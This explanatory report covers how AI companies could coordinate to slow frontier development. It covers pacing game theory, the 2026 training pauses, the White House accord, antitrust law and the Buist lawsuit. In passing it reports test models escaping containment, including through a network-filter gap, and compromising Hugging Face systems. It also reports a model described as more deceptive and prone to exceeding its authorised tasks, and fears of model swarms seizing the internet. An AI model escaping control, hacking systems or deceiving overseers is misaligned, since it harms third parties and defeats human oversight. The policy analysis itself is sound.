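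A public numerical limit could help AI companies slow down without a contract, because each might stop at the limit if it expected the others to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the limit would be good but worse than other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These weaknesses would make it harder for companies to expect each other to stop, since they can't coordinate on a limit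 if they disagree about who has reached it.

### Hidden capabilities

Firms can deter each other from speeding up by threatening to do the same, but only if they would notice a rival speeding up. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm could speed up for months while its rivals still thought it was going slowly.

Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that cheats builds up a lead during the lag and keeps it even if its rival then races at full speed. The table below applies their formula to the example, again with a 20% discount rate.

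| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 7% | 17 months |
| 10% | about 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the hazard is well above the lower cutoff, a firm that cheats gains some profit from its lead, but not enough to justify the danger to itself. Anything that lets rivals see internal models sooner, such as embedding outside evaluators in each company, makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also examines how quickly rivals can monitor each other, in a race where a firm that stops can't start again.

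In the version with a lag, models create danger only once they are deployed, which is optimistic. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models that the company was testing internally in 2026 got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A secret race can therefore be dangerous before any rival can see it.

### The slowdowns of 2026

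The Hugging Face incident led to the first of several slowdowns. Axios reported in July that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7 the company slowed work on Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both developments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety.

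Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the critical threshold and described the safeguards for its release. Astra was on the market by September 11.

On September 20, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, this time until October 1. Customers could still use ChatGPT and the company's other public services, according to 千龙网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the offline training environments the company had built. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short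 of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no accident had prompted it. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). It also reassigned more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

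*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continued. The promised waiting period would cause a longer delay if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff, as shown in this table of estimates from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

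| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's models, so they don't confirm one another. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

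Lifland estimates that Anthropic gave up about 6% of the progress it would have lost by stopping completely for six weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the company kept moving at close to full speed, which is hard to call pacing unless safety was advancing almost as fast.

### What the delays reveal

A delay may be real restraint, a signal that requires little sacrifice, or something the company wanted anyway. To tell these apart, an analyst can ask how likely it is that a company intending to race would also have delayed.

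Suppose the analyst starts with a 40% belief that a company would match a rival's restraint. Such a company would announce a particular delay with probability 80%. A company that intends to race might announce the same delay with probability 50%, to please regulators or recruits, if the delay would barely set it back. The announcement then raises the analyst's belief only to 52%. If the delay would be so damaging that a racing company would announce it only 10% of the time, the belief rises to 84%.

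By this test, OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival. A company whose models break into other people's systems faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reason to stop and repair its controls even if everyone else races. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is also weak evidence. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Those faults would make it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

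OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a slower race. When Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a pause with rivals, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A pause in training could free processors for paying customers. The safety concern may still have been sincere, but the commercial motive makes the proposal weaker evidence of it.

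Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since the company chose it without an accident prompting it, and also moved staff. The delay may also have been expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a new model would earn an extra $400 million a week for 26 weeks, releasing it six weeks late would lose the developer $2.4 billion, or 23% of those extra earnings, assuming rivals still caught up on the same date.

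But the loss could be far smaller if Anthropic makes up time in later stages of training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Better security also protects the company's own property. And investors didn't treat the news as costly, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, because the stock is volatile and Amodei proposed new laws in the same essay.

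Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The objection is stronger against a limit on everyone, which would help the leader stay ahead, than against a leader slowing down alone, which gives up some of its lead. The six-week slowdown is therefore better evidence of restraint than the essays, and Anthropic most plausibly accepted a real but small disadvantage.

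None of this shows that one company's restraint causes another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in the summer, but they may not have been matching each other. 千龙网 reports that Anthropic had also found three cases of its models escaping during tests, so each company had its own reasons to slow down. Clearer evidence of matching would be a company that held back while its rival did, then sped up soon after the rival released a stronger model. Outsiders would also need to see the training runs to confirm this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

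Amodei believes that good practices also spread through what he calls the race to the top. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, and says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This could work for measures that attract staff without slowing development much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also races to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to race too. Recruitment may therefore make companies more careful in developing AI without slowing any of them down.

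### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their expectations about rivals into their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

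Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

This reasoning matches Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that the danger depends only on the most capable model. Under that assumption, a follower's caution does not reduce the danger once a rival is racing ahead. The argument fails if each reckless developer adds its own danger.

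Clauses like these could in theory discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, since it would know that others might follow. But this works only if the rival would lose more from being copied than it would gain from going first, and a company that is already reckless may not mind being copied. The clauses also mean that a single careless developer, or a mistaken belief that a developer is careless, could lower standards across the industry.

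OpenAI's clause refers to a system that a rival has released, so a rival that raced in secret would build up a lead before triggering the clause. This is the problem that a deployment lag creates. Neither clause commits the company to stronger safeguards when its rivals adopt them. An analyst judging whether a framework supports pacing should look for a promise to slow down when others do, as well as the exceptions for when they don't.

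### Where the model can mislead

With more than two firms, it is harder to be confident that every rival will pace. If a leader thinks that each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of pacing, it should put the chance that all four pace at only 41%, and one that races is enough to push the frontier above the threshold. Anthropic has taken the view that a pause would need the other leading labs to join and a credible way of showing that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

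Both firms in the model also know the hazard and where the threshold is. Real developers don't, but they learn from accidents that fall short of a catastrophe, and the model leaves out this learning. If OpenAI's escapes convinced several companies that they had already passed the threshold, those accidents may have done more to slow development than any announcement.

The speed of safety progress, g, is fixed in the model, but companies can change it. If Anthropic's staff transfers and similar moves elsewhere raised g from 0.5 to 0.7, the two cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 15% to 3% and 9%. Pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 4%, where racing had been the only equilibrium. Each firm would still prefer its rival to pay for the research. If safety researchers need more capable AI models to make progress, slowing down could also lower g and undo part of the gain.

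## Designing a slowdown agreement that companies would keep

Companies that won't slow down alone may do so under an agreement if each expects to earn more by keeping it than by cheating. Courts may not enforce such an agreement, because antitrust law restricts what competitors can promise one another. It would then have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each company would prefer to keep it even without legal enforcement. Whether that is possible depends largely on how soon the other companies would notice cheating and whether they could still respond effectively.

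### How repeated play can sustain restraint

Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma now earn their payoffs every month. Each gets T = 72 by racing while the other holds back, R = 50 if both hold back, and P = 40 if both race. In a single month, racing earns more whatever the rival does. Over many months, however, each developer can promise to hold back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and threaten to race forever after that.

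Let δ be the weight a developer puts on next month's income compared with this month's. If δ is 0.95, earning 100 next month is worth as much as earning 95 now. Holding back forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats earns T for the k months before its rival finds out, and P in every later month. That is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

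δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the fraction is 22/32, or about 0.69. At δ = 0.95, δ^7 is 0.70 and δ^8 is 0.66, so the rival must discover the cheating within 7 months. At δ = 0.90, the deadline is 3 months.

Interest rates alone would put δ much closer to 1. At 10% a year it would be 0.992 a month, and the rival would have almost four years. But δ also reflects the chance that next month's income never arrives because someone wins the race or a catastrophe ends it. If the race has a 5% chance of ending each month, it lasts 20 months on average and δ can't be above 0.95; at 10%, it lasts ten months and δ can't be above 0.90. Developers that expect the race to end soon therefore need much faster detection.

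A known end date is even worse. Nobody can punish cheating in the last month, so both developers race then. Since they will race in the last month regardless, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the month before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so both race from the first month.

The parties can give themselves more time to detect cheating by changing the payoffs.

| Change to the example | Months allowed at δ = 0.95 | Months allowed at δ = 0.90 |
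|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| Cheating earns 60 a month instead of 72 | 13 | 6 |
| Racing together earns 20 instead of 40 | 16 | 8 |
| A cheater pays a fine of 200 on discovery | 12 | 8 |
| Keeping the agreement earns 45 instead of 50 | 3 | 1 |

Even unreliable inspections can deter cheating. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, a monthly inspection with a 12% chance of finding a breach is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At δ = 0.90, a 25% chance is enough.

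The threat to race forever may be hard to believe, because after a breach both developers would gain by forgiving it and resuming the agreement. A shorter punishment can work if detection is fast. At δ = 0.95, deterring a developer that can cheat for three months before being caught requires at least nine months of racing afterwards. If it can cheat for seven months, the punishment has to last almost five years. This punishment also exposes the public to the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, which is a strong reason to prefer fines.

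### When a lead can't be recovered

The calculation assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as its rival starts racing too. In AI development, the cheater may keep better models, more customers and faster research tools. Suppose each month of secret racing adds 2 to the cheater's monthly earnings after discovery, compared with an even race. At δ = 0.95, the rival then has 3 months to discover the cheating instead of 7. After five months of secret racing, the cheater would earn 50 a month even after discovery, as much as it earned by holding back, so the threat of its rival racing would no longer deter it.

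If a company can win outright by secretly racing for a few months, the game is effectively played once, because a rival that discovers the breach afterwards can't respond usefully.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses this problem for two countries, and the logic carries over to companies. The other side can respond to a breach only until the cheater's gain becomes decisive. If it discovers the breach within this response window, both go back to racing; otherwise, the cheater keeps the full benefit. Cheating then brings no expected gain when the chance of timely discovery is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. The two developers would need a 69% chance, while 32% is enough under Gan's illustrative payoffs, which make cheating less tempting.

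The response window shrinks as chips accumulate. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped, if it cheats from the start of the pause. It needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The honest party also needs time to restart its programme, so the time available for detection is shorter than the window.

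The threat to restart must also be believable. In the example, the honest developer would race after a breach, because racing would earn it P = 40 and continuing to hold back would earn it only S = 18. In a game of chicken, P is below S, so a developer whose rival cheated would do better to stay slow, and the rival would not believe its threat to restart.

### What to limit and when

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed an agreement of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions. The first relies on public pressure, the second relies on an agreement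 among developers, the third adds a single auditor who tests every developer's models, and the fourth makes testing and pausing a legal duty.

A developer is more willing to admit that its model is dangerous if its rivals will pause too. In the example, a developer that reports a failed test has its income fall from 40 to 18 if it pauses alone, but rise to 50 if its report makes everyone pause. It may still be tempted to hide the result and let a rival's failure trigger the pause, so an outside tester is useful even among developers that want the scheme to work.

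The companies could limit releases, training or computing power. A limit on releases is the easiest to check because anyone can see a new product. But it lets a company build up a lead in private, and it would not have covered the models that escaped from OpenAI in the summer, which were unreleased. A limit on large training runs covers more, but companies can keep improving their models in other ways, as Anthropic did during its pretraining delay.

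A cap on all the computing power a company uses for capability research would close that gap. It would also be harder to check, because the same chips serve customers and an inspector would have to tell the two uses apart. A model writing training data for its successor may look much like a model answering a customer's questions. A company might also evade the cap by using hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that inspectors could detect a site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it relies on a single analysis for that figure and doesn't establish the smallest site they could detect.

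Alaga and Schuett's narrower limit, which covers only work related to the dangerous capability, costs companies less and so leaves R higher. But a company can dispute whether its project is related. Coding skill, for instance, helps with both ordinary software and cyberattacks, so a pause on work related to hacking might cover most of a developer's business or almost none of it, depending on how "related" is interpreted.

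The agreement also needs a careful rule for lifting the limit. As a fixed end date approached, the threat of punishment would weaken, because everyone would expect to race afterwards anyway. Lifting the limit when developers reach a safety threshold avoids this if nobody can predict when that will happen, but it gives developers a reason to argue for an easy test. Chips also accumulate during a pause, so if the limit were lifted all at once, developers would advance faster than they did before the pause. Raising the limit gradually would prevent that jump.

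### Who checks and what follows a breach

Rivals have reason to look for cheating, but inspecting each other's data centres would expose trade secrets. An independent auditor can confirm compliance without passing those secrets on, but it may depend on the company it inspects for income. Suppose an auditor would lose $20 million in future fees by reporting a breach. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of being exposed and losing $50 million in other business. The expected loss from silence is $15 million, which is less than the loss from reporting, so it stays silent. If all the companies paid into a common fund and somebody else appointed the auditors, reporting a breach would no longer cost the auditor its fees.

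Developers will also reject an agreement if verification costs them more than they gain from it. In the example, each gains 10 a month compared with racing, so neither will accept inspections that cost it more than 10 a month, including any harm from leaked secrets.

Someone has to collect a fine, so the companies could each deposit money with a third party, which would pay it out if an auditor confirmed a breach. Deposits deter small breaches better than the threat of abandoning the agreement, because nobody wants to restart a dangerous race over a minor overrun.

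False accusations can also end an agreement. If an auditor has a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing each of three companies, an agreement that collapses at the first accusation lasts about 17 months on average. A second inspection before any punishment would prevent most of these collapses, but it leaves less time to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how to respond after detection and what would make that response a deterrent, so a proposal based only on better detection is incomplete.

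Companies outside an agreement can weaken it even when all its members are honest. If an outsider takes enough customers to lower each member's income from 50 to 45, the table shows that members have only 3 months to detect cheating at δ = 0.95. If their income falls below 40, they would rather race. Members can respond by admitting the outsider, persuading chip suppliers to restrict its purchases, or loosening the limit when the outsider gets close. The last option is the easiest to arrange, but it lets one fast outsider set the pace for everyone.

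### From the July statement to the White House accord

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 asked the US government to support work on the tools for pacing but left the terms of any agreement open. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed the statement, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

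On 12 September, Amodei turned the general request into a plan. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

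His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support to be legal.
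3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with proper attention to the difficulty of verifying it.

The first step improves detection and the second sets the limit. This order makes sense because a company has little reason to accept a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are obeying it.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all voiced support. According to Stan (2026), Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Stan's article, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, covers a suit that four consumers filed over the alleged pact.

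The agreement that the companies actually signed was different. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

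- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that laws might make sense later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

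The government then set up a task force to follow through on the accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC were to lead it, according to a 4 October report (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

On 3 December, Trump's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, and they agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment on board committees is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, in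 the White House's words, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The companies that wanted pacing have meanwhile acted outside the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their own training. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's list of them includes a speed limit, which the accord lacks, to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), along with risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier.

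### Judging the accord as an agreement

The accord doesn't answer most of the questions that a slowdown agreement has to settle.

| Design choice | Alaga and Schuett's scheme | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Research and development related to a dangerous capability | No limit on development |
| What triggers the limit | A failed evaluation | No trigger |
| What lifts the limit | Reaching safety thresholds | Not applicable |
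| Who checks | The developer, or one auditor for everybody | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
| What follows a breach | Public pressure, the agreed terms or the law, depending on the version | No penalty |
| How it treats outsiders | Only the legal version binds the unwilling | It binds no one outside the six |

A company could double the speed of its research without breaking the accord. Its rivals would have no breach to detect, so the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in a repeated game would not deter it.

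In Gan's model of three racing developers, the accord likewise leaves each developer with an incentive to hurry, and faster racing would undo part of any safety gain from the audits. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

Successful audits can also make a later slowdown agreement harder to keep, though less urgent. In the two-developer example, if better controls halved both risks of catastrophe, racing would be less dangerous, so T would rise to 76 and P to 45. The chance of catastrophe when both race would fall from 20% to 10%, which is a large benefit. But at δ = 0.95, the developers would have to detect cheating on a slowdown within 3 months instead of 7.

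Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This argument is weaker than the one about audits. The developers in Gan's model choose their research share once and can't react to one another, so the model leaves out the threat of retaliation. A pledge might hold if rivals could quickly see that somebody had broken it and could still catch up.

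The accord provides little of that visibility. Its auditors check whether safety controls work, and, as Gan notes, it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. But it does give outside auditors access to all six companies, if they keep to the timetable. An auditor who already has access to a company's training systems could probably also measure its research computing, so a later agreement on speed could build on this arrangement. Nvidia's signature could be useful too, because the leading chip supplier could help restrain companies that refuse to join, though the accord doesn't require it to.

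It is also fair to judge the accord by its own aims. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments, and the accord addresses that failure. If its controls stop such escapes, it will have been useful without slowing anyone down.

### What the critics get right

Karpf objects to self-policing, and criticised Amodei's embedded evaluators on this ground before the accord existed. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the people they check, Karpf argues, will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and evaluators whom the industry pays equally well have a stake in its success. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed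 in a fraud scandal.

The objection is stronger against the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. But it depends on who appoints and pays the evaluators, and that can change. Publicly funded evaluators with a legal right of entry would face less pressure, even if they worked in the same offices.

Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting their position. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". No company keeps a self-enforcing agreement that leaves it worse off, so a benefit to Anthropic isn't a flaw in itself. The proposals should be judged on whether they also benefit followers and the public.

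An agreement that freezes the current ranking may well give followers too little reason to keep it. Suppose holding back together earns the leader 60 a month and the follower 40, while racing would give each 40. At δ = 0.95, the leader would keep the agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for 19 months. The follower gains nothing from the agreement, so it would cheat no matter how quickly it was caught. The leader could offer it a larger share, for instance by letting it catch up before the limit applies to both. A refusal would be some evidence for the critics' suspicion. The public's interest needs separate protection, because two companies that share the gains evenly may still be overcharging their customers.

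The accord's most serious weakness is its lack of penalties. The threat of regulation after a scandal could deter cheating if it were credible. If the discovery of a breach led to rules that cost each company 15 a month, each would earn 25 instead of 40 when they all raced, and at δ = 0.95 the companies would have 14 months to detect cheating. But Mascellino reports that Trump has pushed back on calls for new safety rules and wants AI companies to police themselves.

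A modest extension would turn the accord into the beginnings of a slowdown agreement. The signatories would set a ceiling on research computing, jointly fund auditors to report each month whether each company was below it, and put up deposits that a company would forfeit for a confirmed breach. The auditors could report only "above" or "below" to protect trade secrets. But direct competitors would still be agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products and to punish any company that went faster, which is close to how a cartel operates.

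## Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A slowdown agreement and a cartel both need a limit, a way to detect anyone who exceeds it, and a penalty. Oil producers that want a higher price, for example, set quotas, watch each other's exports and flood the market if somebody cheats. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to look at how the limit affects customers and everyone else.

Companies can profit from a slowdown even if their technology is harmless. In the patent race example, an agreement to invest less would have raised each firm's expected profit by $0.4 billion and made the public wait 1.6 years longer for the discovery. Companies still have this ordinary cartel motive when the technology is dangerous.

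Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown saves AI companies $2 billion in research costs, deprives subscribers of improvements worth $6 billion, and makes a $400 billion catastrophe less likely.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected harm avoided | Companies' gain | Subscribers' loss | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | $12 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
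| 1 point | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| 0.5 points | $2 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | −$2 billion |

The companies would sign in every row, so we can't infer which row is true from their willingness to sign. We can't infer it from their executives' sincerity either, since executives who honestly believe the first row is true may be wrong.

### How American law sorts agreements

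Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. The court won't consider the reasons for it. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually belong to this group, because they nearly always harm customers. Executives who take part can go to prison.

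Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices in a market that the companies dominate. If the companies answer that it also benefits competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The method a court chooses can decide the case. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause would look much like a promise between rivals to hold back their products. A court that saw it as an output limit could condemn it without hearing any evidence about safety. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football, to show how firmly courts treat such limits. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports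 league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI companies can make products without agreeing on anything, so they would need a different argument for the same treatment.

Legal risk also depends on how a pause works. Felstead sees little risk in one version proposed by Alaga and Schuett, where each developer decides for itself under public pressure, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal agreement carries the most risk. The version with a shared auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A plaintiff would use the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective as evidence of an agreement.

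### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a safety defence. The society's ethical code banned members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that engineers who bid too low might cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Under the rule of reason, companies may defend an agreement by arguing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

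In the top row of the table, the slowdown is worthwhile because it avoids $12 billion of expected harm, most of it to people who have never bought an AI subscription. A court that follows *Professional Engineers* may leave out the $12 billion, including the externality that justifies the agreement, and count only the subscribers' $6 billion loss.

Developers could argue that safety benefits competition. If customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, a common test could make them more willing to buy and help careful companies win business. That argument suits shared tests and incident reports much better than a limit on speed. Felstead thinks there may also be merit in arguing that AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. Courts might then treat monitored pauses triggered by failed tests more leniently, but no company can rely on that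 when it signs an agreement.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which lowers the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

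The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe a deal that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat the essay as the proposal, and supportive replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis on the same day as the acceptance. As Stan explains, they find the confirmation in a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic was by then several weeks old.

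The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one shows intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

The agreement may be hard to prove. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff who alleges a conspiracy has to state facts that make one plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals alone isn't enough. Talks lasting several weeks are more than similar behaviour, but the companies may have been discussing tests or security. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean showing outsiders that its models are safe without slowing down. Lehane's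 remark didn't mention SpaceXAI.

The companies' own account of the race may help the plaintiffs. Courts looking for a hidden agreement give weight to conduct that makes no sense for a company acting alone. If a developer says that slowing down alone would be ruinous and then slows down, a judge may infer that it expected its rivals to do the same. But that expectation needn't come from a promise. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, each firm holds back because it can see the other holding back. American law lets a company watch a rival and match its speed in this way, though promising to do so is legally risky.

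To an economist, Anthropic's November delay is good evidence of real restraint because no accident forced it. A plaintiff could use the same fact to argue that Anthropic probably stopped because of a deal. Anthropic would answer that improving alignment and security was reason enough.

Harm to subscribers looks like the weakest part of the case. In an analysis that Hetzscholdt (2026) published as *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, ChatGPT-5.6 reaches the same view because the alleged pact was so recent. If the pact delayed a better model by three months, and 20 million subscribers would each have valued the improvement at $5 a month, their loss would be $300 million. Triple damages under the Sherman Act would make that $900 million. To prove the loss, the plaintiffs would have to show when each company would have released its models without a pact, and separate the pact's effect from slowdowns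 with other causes, such as OpenAI slowing work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, for which they need to show only a threat of harm.

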